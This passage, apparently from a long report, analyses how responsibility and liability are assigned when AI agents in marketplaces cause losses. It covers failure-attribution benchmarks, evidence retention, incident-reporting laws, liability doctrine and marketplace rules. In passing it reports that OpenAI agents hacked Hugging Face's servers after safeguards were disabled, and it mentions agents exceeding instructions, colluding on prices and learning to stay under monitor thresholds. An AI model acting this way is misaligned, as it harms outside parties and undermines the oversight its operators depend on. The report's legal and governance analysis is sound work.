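The experiment most relevant to disputes between firms is in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well failures could be traced when investigators saw more or less of the record. The paper uses 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, its main method identified the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that people could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the original Who&When dataset from outputs alone. A buyer investigating a supplier's agent normally sees only its outputs unless the contract grants more access. Rerunning the system to test suspected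 causes raised step accuracy to 33.3%, but a buyer can't rerun an agent that the supplier hosts.

### Cause and responsibility

The benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose the supplier in the disputed purchase finds its backup and learns that the sales agent dropped the words "in total". Zhang and colleagues would call this the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the loss. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to check for such mistakes, they would attribute the failure to the missed check. So if the buyer had told its agent to confirm the memory in every offer, Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure in the same log to the buyer's agent.

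Both answers are valid. An engineer fixing the sales agent needs the first, and one investigating why the buyer's safeguard failed needs the second. A tool that reports "the responsible agent" gives only one of these answers, so the firms should find out which rule it uses to select an agent before they argue about its result.

Sometimes no single step fully explains the loss. In *VERSE* (2026), researchers inserted faults into successful runs. Two faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either did alone. *POIROT* (2026) allows a failure in a medical system to be attributed jointly to several agents, a piece of hardware and a person. With seven components, each either involved or not, there are 128 possible answers (2⁷) instead of seven.

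Responsibility depends on facts that an execution log may not contain, such as who promised to check the memory, who could have stopped the order, and who chose to delete tool results after 30 days. Which of these facts matter legally is a separate question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends letting automated tools rank likely causes but having a named person make any decision that assigns responsibility to an organisation. The record should keep the tool's proposal separate from the person's signed decision. This takes little effort and lets the losing side see whether anyone examined the evidence.

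### Confidentiality and the cost of keeping evidence

Firms would prefer to share as little as possible, because the purchasing agent's log contains the buyer's spending limit and the sales agent's may contain the lowest price the supplier would accept. The two firms might agree to share only metadata, such as which tools ran, in what order and with what status. Zhu and Pu tested how well models could diagnose failures from such records, using artificial workflows with known faults. The models still detected almost every failure, but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers hid only the agents' decisions, no model found the origin of any failure.

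Full records didn't guarantee success either. The five models found between 33.8% and 97.2% of origins in the artificial workflows, but only 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive steps in 218 real failures collected by Chen and colleagues.

As a workable compromise, organisations can exchange hashes immediately and reveal content only in a dispute. The vendor keeps the stock system's answer private and logs its hash. If the buyer complains, the vendor shows the answer, and the buyer checks it against the hash. The vendor must add a long random number to each item before hashing it, or the buyer could guess the contents. For example, if the supplier's minimum price is a whole number of dollars up to $20,000, a computer can hash all 20,000 possibilities in under a second and find the match.

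The vendor can also hash each field separately and combine the hashes in a small Merkle tree. It can then reveal the memory figure and its random number while keeping the minimum price hidden. A firm that can choose what to disclose will prefer to reveal the entries that help it, but numbering the entries at least shows how many it has withheld. If the withheld entries seem important, the two sides can let an outside examiner read the whole log and report only what is relevant to the dispute.

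These records work only while organisations keep the content itself, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted answer from its hash. Storage is rarely the obstacle. If a marketplace handles 100,000 purchases a month and each produces 2 megabytes of messages and tool results, two years of records take up 4.8 terabytes. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about $96 a month. The bigger problems are the risk of theft, the work of searching the records, and legal duties to delete personal data.

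Vendors should keep records for longer than customers have to complain. If the marketplace allows complaints for 90 days, a vendor that deletes tool results after 30 days will not have that evidence for complaints made in the last 60 days. The vendor could delete routine data after 120 days, keep the hashes for longer and suspend deletion for any order in dispute.

### Reporting incidents

People need to be told about an error that affects them, because otherwise they won't know to ask for the record. If the vendor discovers that its sales agent has been dropping the words "in total", suppliers need to know within hours so that they can stop taking orders. Buyers who have already paid need to know soon afterwards. If the error affects one order in 50 and the vendor's customers take 200 orders a day, each day's delay adds four bad orders, and a 15-day delay adds 60. The vendor can send a short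 first notice saying that it doesn't yet know the cause, and send corrections later.

The law mostly addresses much larger harms, and its deadlines vary widely.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | How soon | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems, to national authorities | At most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
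| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
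| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of the duties in the table would normally cover two servers with too little memory. California's law, for example, covers events such as the loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The duties also require reports to public authorities, so an affected company may still learn of an incident as late as Hugging Face did, or not at all. For ordinary failures, buyers depend on their contracts and the marketplace's rules to require a warning.

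A 2026 case in Australia involved two delays. A portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June. The company involved became aware of this in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the company found out.

The laws in the table may not have applied to this case, but their deadlines are a useful comparison. With a limit of 72 hours from awareness, the company would have had to report by 3 September at the latest. A 15-day limit might have made no difference, because a company that found out at the end of August would have had until the middle of September. Neither limit would have shortened the gap between June and August, since both start only when someone notices. Only better monitoring could have done that, and a strict deadline may even give a careless firm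 a reason not to look.

Aviation uses a different method, confidential reporting, to learn about problems early. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for it. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

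The system has collected roughly two million reports and uses them to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about hazards, including ones that have not yet caused an accident. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, which makes the system's effect hard to measure.

A similar scheme for agents would need a host that neither sells agents nor punishes the firms that run them. It would also need to offer companies something in return for reporting, because they have no licence to protect, as pilots do, and may fear losing customers. The scheme would be most useful for failures caught in time. If the buyer had noticed the missing words before paying, it would have had no claim and little reason to tell anyone, and the vendor's other customers would have kept receiving the same ambiguous offers.

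## Deciding who answers for harm

Even if the records show that the sales agent dropped the words "in total" from its offer, they don't settle who has to pay for the buyer's missing memory.

| Question | Likely answer in the server purchase | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The sales agent, and the buyer's agent, which never checked the memory | The logs |
| Who owes an explanation? | The supplier owes one to the buyer, and the vendor owes one to the supplier | Contracts and each firm's role |
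| Who deserves blame? | The vendor, if it knew of the fault and ignored it; otherwise perhaps nobody | What each party knew and could have prevented |
| Who has to pay? | The supplier, because the agent made the offer in its name | The contract and the law of liability |

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. A company can face one without the other. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Office of Attorney General Sunday) describes how state attorneys general pressed the company for transparency about the Hugging Face attack. A full explanation would not have compensated anyone. Conversely, companies that settle lawsuits without admitting fault pay but explain little.

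Whether a party is to blame for harm depends on the standard applied. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a test of intention, which a party meets if it chose freely and knew the facts, from a test of negligence, which it meets if it caused damage that it could reasonably have foreseen. A vendor that never tested its agent on memory quotations would escape blame under the test of intention, because it didn't know about the fault, but probably not under the test of negligence.

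### How responsibility gets lost or misplaced

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed, known and been free to refuse, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

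Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor testing and missing hardware safeguards all contributed, so no single person had obviously caused the injuries. She describes three other obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software companies disclaim liability for products they own. Blaming the computer is even more tempting with an AI agent, because the agent did choose the words in the offer.

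Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can take the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, but the pattern is easy to recognise. If the purchasing manager has ten seconds to approve each order, her name is on every approval, though she has no real chance to notice two missing words.

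Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a therapist who supervises several language models and must take over when one gives a flagged answer. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare looking for errors in polished AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph.

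Supply chains make the problem of many hands worse. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that several companies may together produce a system's behaviour while none controls all of it. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit they call the accountability horizon. The buyer can see the supplier but not the supplier's vendor. The model developer knows the vendor but probably doesn't know that its model is quoting prices for servers.

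Percy and d'Avila Garcez revise a 2021 framework that centred on the company building an AI application. They want each company in the supply chain to answer for its own contribution, and to give the next company documents, certificates and contractual promises to rely on. They also want continuous monitoring of results after deployment, and some accountability for users who misuse a system, without relieving developers of theirs.

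Their proposal is conceptual, and its weak point is the assumption that holding each part accountable makes the whole accountable. Good documentation of either Amazon bookseller's pricing program would not have revealed how the two would interact. Monitoring the resulting prices would have exposed the problem, because an absurd price is visible whichever program caused it.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

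Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. With AI agents, who that is can depend on how many deployers use the same model.

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing someone else a $500,000 loss, and a precaution would reduce the chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $5,000, saving $15,000. If the deployer can achieve this for $5,000, perhaps with an approval step, the precaution is worth taking. If the developer could achieve the same reduction by changing the model for $20,000, the change would cost more than it saved for one deployer. But if 1,000 deployers use the model and face the same risk, the change costs $20 per deployer and saves $15 million in total. The change is cheaper than separate precautions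 if there are more than four deployers.

A developer can have a reason to act even if it bears only a small share of the loss. With 1,000 deployers, the $20,000 change saves the developer money if it bears just over 0.13% of their combined $15 million in losses. A deployer, however, must bear more than a third of its own $15,000 loss before a $5,000 precaution saves it money. A rule could therefore leave most of each loss with the deployer and still give a large developer a strong incentive to act.

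The developer and the deployer also each need to know what precautions the other has taken. If the developer has already reduced the chance of harm to 1%, a precaution by the deployer that halves it again would prevent only $2,500 in expected harm and is no longer worth its $5,000 cost.

All this assumes that the companies know the probabilities and can pay. A deployer with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the original precaution would save it $3,000 at most. It would do better to skip the precaution and risk bankruptcy.

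### Treating the agent's acts as the deployer's

The simplest rule makes the deployer answer for whatever its agent does. The deployer chose the agent, set its permissions and profits from its work, and the other side can usually identify the deployer. But the deployer may be unable to correct the model. If developers bear no liability, 1,000 deployers might each spend $5,000 on a problem that one developer could fix for $20,000.

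American law already settles much of the question of who answers for harm caused by AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software bind the firm that uses it to a contract no person has reviewed. Courts elsewhere have also been unsympathetic to firms that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a wrong answer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay compensation.

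The details are hard to borrow from agency law, which governs people who act for others. Dickinson Wright notes that the leading American summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has divided loyalties, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work for AI agents. An AI sales agent isn't motivated by a commission, and it can send hundreds of offers before anyone reads one.

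Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would borrow a central idea of agency law, the duty of loyalty. A shopping agent would have to serve the consumer, even on a platform that supplied it. Goodman (2026) observes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that this duty requires agents that can understand a user's interests and users who can follow what their agents do, and that neither condition is met yet.

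Courts may also have to decide what a deployer knew when only its software was involved. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore removed most of the normal offers. B2C2's trading program used a fallback price that its programmer had set, and sold Ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that reversing them breached the contract.

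The buyers had traded by mistake, but the court would have released them from the trades only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had written. Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed the trades to be reversed, because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something was wrong. The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model, which can make an offer that nobody wrote or foresaw.

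### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the injured party must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts sometimes compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent, following Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A deployer that skips a $5,000 precaution that would prevent $15,000 in expected losses would fail this test. Negligence rewards care and can apply to developers and vendors as well as deployers. But the injured party often has to prove what went wrong inside a system it can't inspect, and there are few settled standards of care for AI agents.

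A defendant may argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Several companies have published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, so a deployer can hardly claim that such behaviour was unpredictable.

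The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, also takes the view that existing rules such as negligence can deal with harm caused by AI. It set this out in a draft statement released for consultation in January 2026, along with its view that an AI system can't itself be liable because it isn't a legal person. The taskforce's statements don't bind courts, although English judges have relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets.

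Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful, so it affects how much the party uses its agents as well as how carefully. Suppose the deployer in the $500,000 example takes the $5,000 precaution, which leaves an expected loss of $5,000, and the agent earns it $8,000. Under negligence, the deployer makes $3,000 because the victims bear the remaining loss. Under strict liability, the agent costs the deployer $10,000, which is $2,000 more than it earns, so the deployer does better to switch it off. Switching it off is the right result if nobody else benefits from the agent, but not if the agent also saves the deployer's customers $5,000 that they don't pay for.

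Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open legal question. They warn that it could discourage firms from using agents unless the firms can manage and insure the risk. This warning supports their own proposal for a legal registry for agents, which is meant to help firms do that.

### Liability for defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. For AI agents, this puts pressure on the companies that can change the software. But it is less clear when an agent is defective. A car whose brakes fail once in 1,000 journeys is plainly defective, but a sales agent that misquotes one offer in 1,000 may be more accurate than the employee it replaced.

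The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

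None of this helps the engineering firm with its servers, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, loss of data or damage to property, except property they use only for work. Someone whose home burned down because an agent misconfigured a heating system could have a claim, but a company that bought too little memory has to rely on its contract.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over harm involving AI systems. It included rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules.

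A US federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed in 2025, though this doesn't mean they will succeed. The AI LEAD Act, a bill described in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Hawley), would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

### Several defendants, or the agent itself

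If several companies are liable for the same harm, the law can let the victim collect full compensation from one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares. For example, if a court finds the developer 60% responsible for a $500,000 loss and the deployer 40%, the victim could collect the full amount from the deployer, which could then claim $300,000 from the developer. The new European directive uses this kind of joint liability.

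Joint liability spares the victim from arguing about how to split the loss, and protects it if one company goes bankrupt. The deployer takes on both problems instead. It pays $300,000 more than its share if the developer is insolvent, or if the deployer has signed a contract giving up its right to recover that money from the developer. Joint liability also encourages victims to sue the richest defendant, even if that defendant played a small part. It doesn't help a victim who can't show that any of the companies was liable.

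A more radical proposal is to make the agent a legal person, as a company is, so that it could own assets and pay its own debts. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The best argument for this is that victims could sue one defendant, with a fund to pay claims, without having to trace everyone who contributed to the harm. This could matter when nobody admits to running the agent.

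But somebody has to put money into the fund. If the vendor gave its sales agent $10,000 and the agent caused a $500,000 loss, victims would recover 2% of their losses, and the vendor would keep its earlier profits. A penalty also wouldn't deter the agent the way it deters a company's managers. An owner required to contribute enough to cover likely losses could pay victims directly, without the law having to create a new kind of legal person.

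### What the EU's AI Act asks of each company

The EU AI Act mainly sets safety duties and doesn't determine who compensates a victim, but it does assign responsibility along the supply chain. A company takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will give, though many free, open-source components are exempt.

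Deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules would push the accountability horizon back a little, but the high-risk duties don't begin to apply until December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

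An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk under the act, while one that buys servers would not. The engineering firm could still copy the written agreement on information and access into its own contracts.

### The cases against OpenAI

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is testing several of these rules at once. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. LASST is seeking a court order against unauthorised access and unsafe practices.

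Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access. LASST alleges that people at the company either knew or deliberately avoided knowing, and points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

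LASST may find it just as difficult to show that it was harmed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group claims it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case would be simpler if Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered, were the plaintiff.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta does not have to show that his office was a victim. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

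IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The state says OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but court orders and the surrender of profits may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

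Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. This might persuade people that the industry needs common rules, but it is weaker as a defence because a known problem is easier to foresee. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when IBTimes UK reported on them.

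Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Pleading so many legal theories is sensible when nobody knows which one a court will accept.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had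 reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

The bill's standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

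### Contracts that move the loss to customers

Contracts can shift a loss before any court considers who was at fault. Dickinson Wright reports that an unnamed major AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A business may also have to answer for its customers' behaviour. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company whose public chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude could break Anthropic's usage policy because of what visitors do with the chatbot.

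Such terms can reasonably be defended, because a developer that charges a few cents for a request can't know whether the customer will use the answer to draft a birthday message or order $18,400 of hardware, and the customer can add checks suited to the task. But the terms remove the developer's financial reason to make the $20,000 change that would protect all 1,000 deployers. The deployers could together offer to pay for it at $20 each, though each would prefer the others to pay. Competition may work better if customers can tell which developer's model makes fewer mistakes.

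Providers accept some risks when customers insist. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that, from January 2024, Anthropic promised to defend its paying business customers against copyright claims, after Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others had made similar offers. The promises excluded some cases, such as customers who broke the terms of use. These promises fit Calabresi's principle because the developer chose the training data and its customers had no way to check it.

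In the server purchase, the supplier could bear a loss that others caused. Suppose it must refund $18,400 because its offer was misleading. If its contract with the vendor limits the vendor's liability to one month's fee of $300, the supplier bears the other $18,100, minus whatever it gets for the returned servers. The developer's terms may limit its liability to the vendor in the same way. Before signing, the supplier could ask the vendor for a higher limit on losses from wrong quotations, which the vendor can test for, and accept the low limit on losses from incorrect stock data, which the supplier controls.

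These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. If an agent damages an outsider's systems, the outsider can still sue the developer. The EU's new directive also doesn't let companies use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

### Naming a person for every agent and link

A company can't wait for the courts to settle all this before it deploys an agent, but it can decide who will answer for the agent. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. One of the framework's four parts, on making people meaningfully accountable, recommends dividing responsibilities clearly among an organisation's own teams and between the organisation and outside parties such as model developers. It also recommends deciding which actions need a person's approval and checking that people don't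 start approving everything automatically.

For the server purchase, the result could be a short register:

| Agent or link | Who answers | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The buyer's purchasing manager | Read its log, lower its limit and stop it |
| Sales agent | The supplier's head of sales | Correct or withdraw an offer, and order the vendor to suspend the agent |
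| Vendor's hosting of the sales agent | The vendor's operations manager | Suspend the agent within an hour and restore an earlier version |
| Messages and payments in the marketplace | The operator's duty manager | Hold a payment and preserve the records |
| Specification page on the public web | The buyer's purchasing manager | Block the page |

The last column is meant to prevent a moral crumple zone. If the head of sales has to wait three days for the vendor to suspend the agent, the supplier should change the contract or name someone who can act sooner. Each row should have only one name, because two people may each assume that the other is watching. Each person also needs a deputy and enough time for the job. A manager with two hours a week to oversee 40 agents has only three minutes for each.

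The purchasing manager named in the register has to explain what happened and get it corrected, but she isn't personally liable for the firm's losses. The firm pays whatever it owes. The register should include these terms, or employees will have good reason to refuse the role or hide mistakes.

The buyer can fill in its own rows immediately and ask the supplier and the marketplace for the others. The supplier will have to ask the vendor for the name of the person who answers for harm there. Nobody outside the firm will answer for the specification page, so the purchasing manager appears twice. If she doesn't want to answer for what her agent reads there, she can block the page before the agent places an order.

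## Writing rules and remedies for participants

Naming a person for each agent helps the buyer only if the other firms have promised to act on the buyer's complaints. A marketplace can get that promise from all participants at once by requiring them to sign one agreement before they take part. The agreement settles who may join, what the agents' words mean, when an order becomes binding and who pays when something goes wrong. Each clause takes somebody's time or money, and terms that suit an $18,400 hardware order would be far too burdensome for a five-cent data query.

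### Who may join and how their agents must behave

An admission clause should require every agent to have a person or company legally responsible for it. Hoppe explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that under American law an AI agent can't own assets and nobody can sue it. Some schemes require much more. To join the live version of Visa's programme for agent payments, a company needs Visa's approval, several certifications and an entry in a registry that lets Visa check its agents' signatures. Strict admission keeps out sellers that would disappear after the first complaint, but it delays honest newcomers. A marketplace could instead admit a supplier after checking its company records and bank account, and limit it to orders below $2,000 until it has completed 20 orders.

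The next clause defines important terms, and Reid and colleagues suggest including "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". For servers, the agreement might define "memory" as the gigabytes in each machine. No list will cover every product, so the agreement also needs a rule for words it doesn't define. If the arbitrator interprets an unclear offer against the firm that made it, sellers have a reason to write clearly. The operator has to keep the definitions up to date, and they may not fit unusual goods.

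Rules of conduct have to bind the firm, because its agent has nothing that a penalty could take away. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't know an organisation's standards unless someone provides them, and may still fail to balance them against its other instructions. Some prohibitions are easy to write, such as a ban on hiding instructions in messages to other agents, but rules for bargaining are harder. People often bluff about having a better offer elsewhere, and if the agreement doesn't cover bluffing, each agent will follow its model's default behaviour. The marketplace could let an agent refuse to reveal its lowest price but forbid it to invent a rival bid.

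The agreement needs a stronger clause on price-fixing. Sellers profit from price-fixing, so Reid and colleagues want the clause to require every seller to monitor its agents and share the results with the operator. The results would be sensitive and the operator may compete with the sellers, so sellers could reasonably ask for a limit on who sees the results.

### Stopping a mistake before it becomes an order

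Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is meant to buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000, though no single order looks wrong. A marketplace can prevent this by keeping a running total for each buyer and refusing any order that would take the total above a registered limit. The clause that requires this check should also cover its failure. If the marketplace operator lets through an order that exceeds the limit, it seems fair for the operator to pay, since the seller couldn't see the limit. The drawbacks are that the buyer has to tell the operator its budget and that an urgent order may have to wait until someone raises the limit.

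A confirmation clause catches disagreements about the terms. Reid and colleagues propose that both agents send a structured statement of what they are agreeing to before either is committed. In the disputed server purchase, the buyer's agent would have entered 512 gigabytes per server. If the supplier's stock system showed 512 gigabytes in total, a correct entry from the sales agent would have been 256, and the marketplace would have stopped the order. If the sales agent had instead copied the buyer's figure without checking, the order would have gone through, but the supplier would have made a plainly false statement, which is easier to judge than an ambiguous one. The clause adds an extra exchange to every order and delays some orders over harmless differences.

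A cooling-off period gives people time to notice what their agents have done. Suppose orders above $5,000 become final after 24 hours. If the purchasing agent spends $18,400 on Wednesday, even though its limit was cut on Tuesday, the manager receives a notice and has until Thursday to cancel. Until then, the supplier holds two servers without knowing whether the sale will stand. Buyers could also abuse the period by ordering from three suppliers and cancelling two of the orders. A cancellation fee of 1%, or $184 here, would discourage that without making honest mistakes too expensive. A cooling-off period makes little sense for a service that the seller delivers instantly, so a low spending limit is better protection there.

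### Disputes, suspension and readmission

If the agreement doesn't specify whose interpretation counts, each firm can insist that its own agent behaved correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend naming the arbitrators and the standard of evidence in advance. The agreement should also specify what happens when evidence is missing. In the server dispute, the vendor had deleted the stock system's answer, so nobody could tell whether the sales agent or the supplier's data was wrong. An arbitrator could still decide such a case if, under the agreement, a firm that fails to keep a required record loses the point the record would have settled. The supplier would then have to pay and could take up the deletion with its vendor.

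Arbitration at $600 a case may be worthwhile for a $3,000 loss, but not for a $200 one. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines for agents that buy from one another continuously, sometimes in much smaller amounts. A single five-cent payment is not worth contesting, but 10,000 wrong ones add up to $500. An agreement for this kind of trade should let a buyer combine repeated small errors into one claim.

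Some problems need action before an arbitrator can rule. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that automatically suspends agents whose prices move together suspiciously. This will catch some innocent sellers. If five of 1,000 sellers are colluding, and the monitor flags 80% of colluders and 2% of the others, it suspends about 24 sellers, of whom only four are guilty. The first suspension should be short, a person should review it within a day, and the seller should still be able to deliver existing orders. Sellers will want to know exactly what triggers a suspension. However, for a similar control, automatic limits on the use of shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. The operator could publish the kinds of conduct it looks for and disclose the thresholds only to the arbitrator, if a seller appeals.

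Penalties that grow with repeated breaches have helped communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, and they would also suit a marketplace. A first misleading offer might bring a warning, and a third might bring a week's suspension. Before an agent is readmitted, its supplier should show that it has fixed the cause, for example by having the agent pass the tests it failed. The agent should then have a lower order limit for a time. If the supplier caused the problem, the suspension must cover the supplier as well as the agent, or the supplier could launch another agent.

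### How card networks divide losses

Card networks have run an agreement of this kind for decades. A purchase involves the cardholder's bank, called the issuer, and the merchant's bank, called the acquirer. The network's rules bind both banks, which pass them on to their customers by contract. If a buyer disputes a payment, the money can travel back the way it came:

1. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which files the dispute under one of the network's reasons, such as fraud or goods not as described.
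2. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer through the network. This is the chargeback.
3. The acquirer takes it from the merchant.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as proof of delivery.
5. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

The merchant usually bears the loss from fraud in an online card sale. If the card issuer has authenticated the cardholder, for example with a one-time code, the loss generally moves to the issuer. This gives merchants a reason to ask for authentication and issuers a reason to do it well. If a merchant goes bankrupt, its acquirer (the bank that handles its card payments) has to cover the chargebacks, so acquirers vet merchants and may hold back part of risky merchants' income. A marketplace for agents could similarly require each small supplier to have a solvent guarantor.

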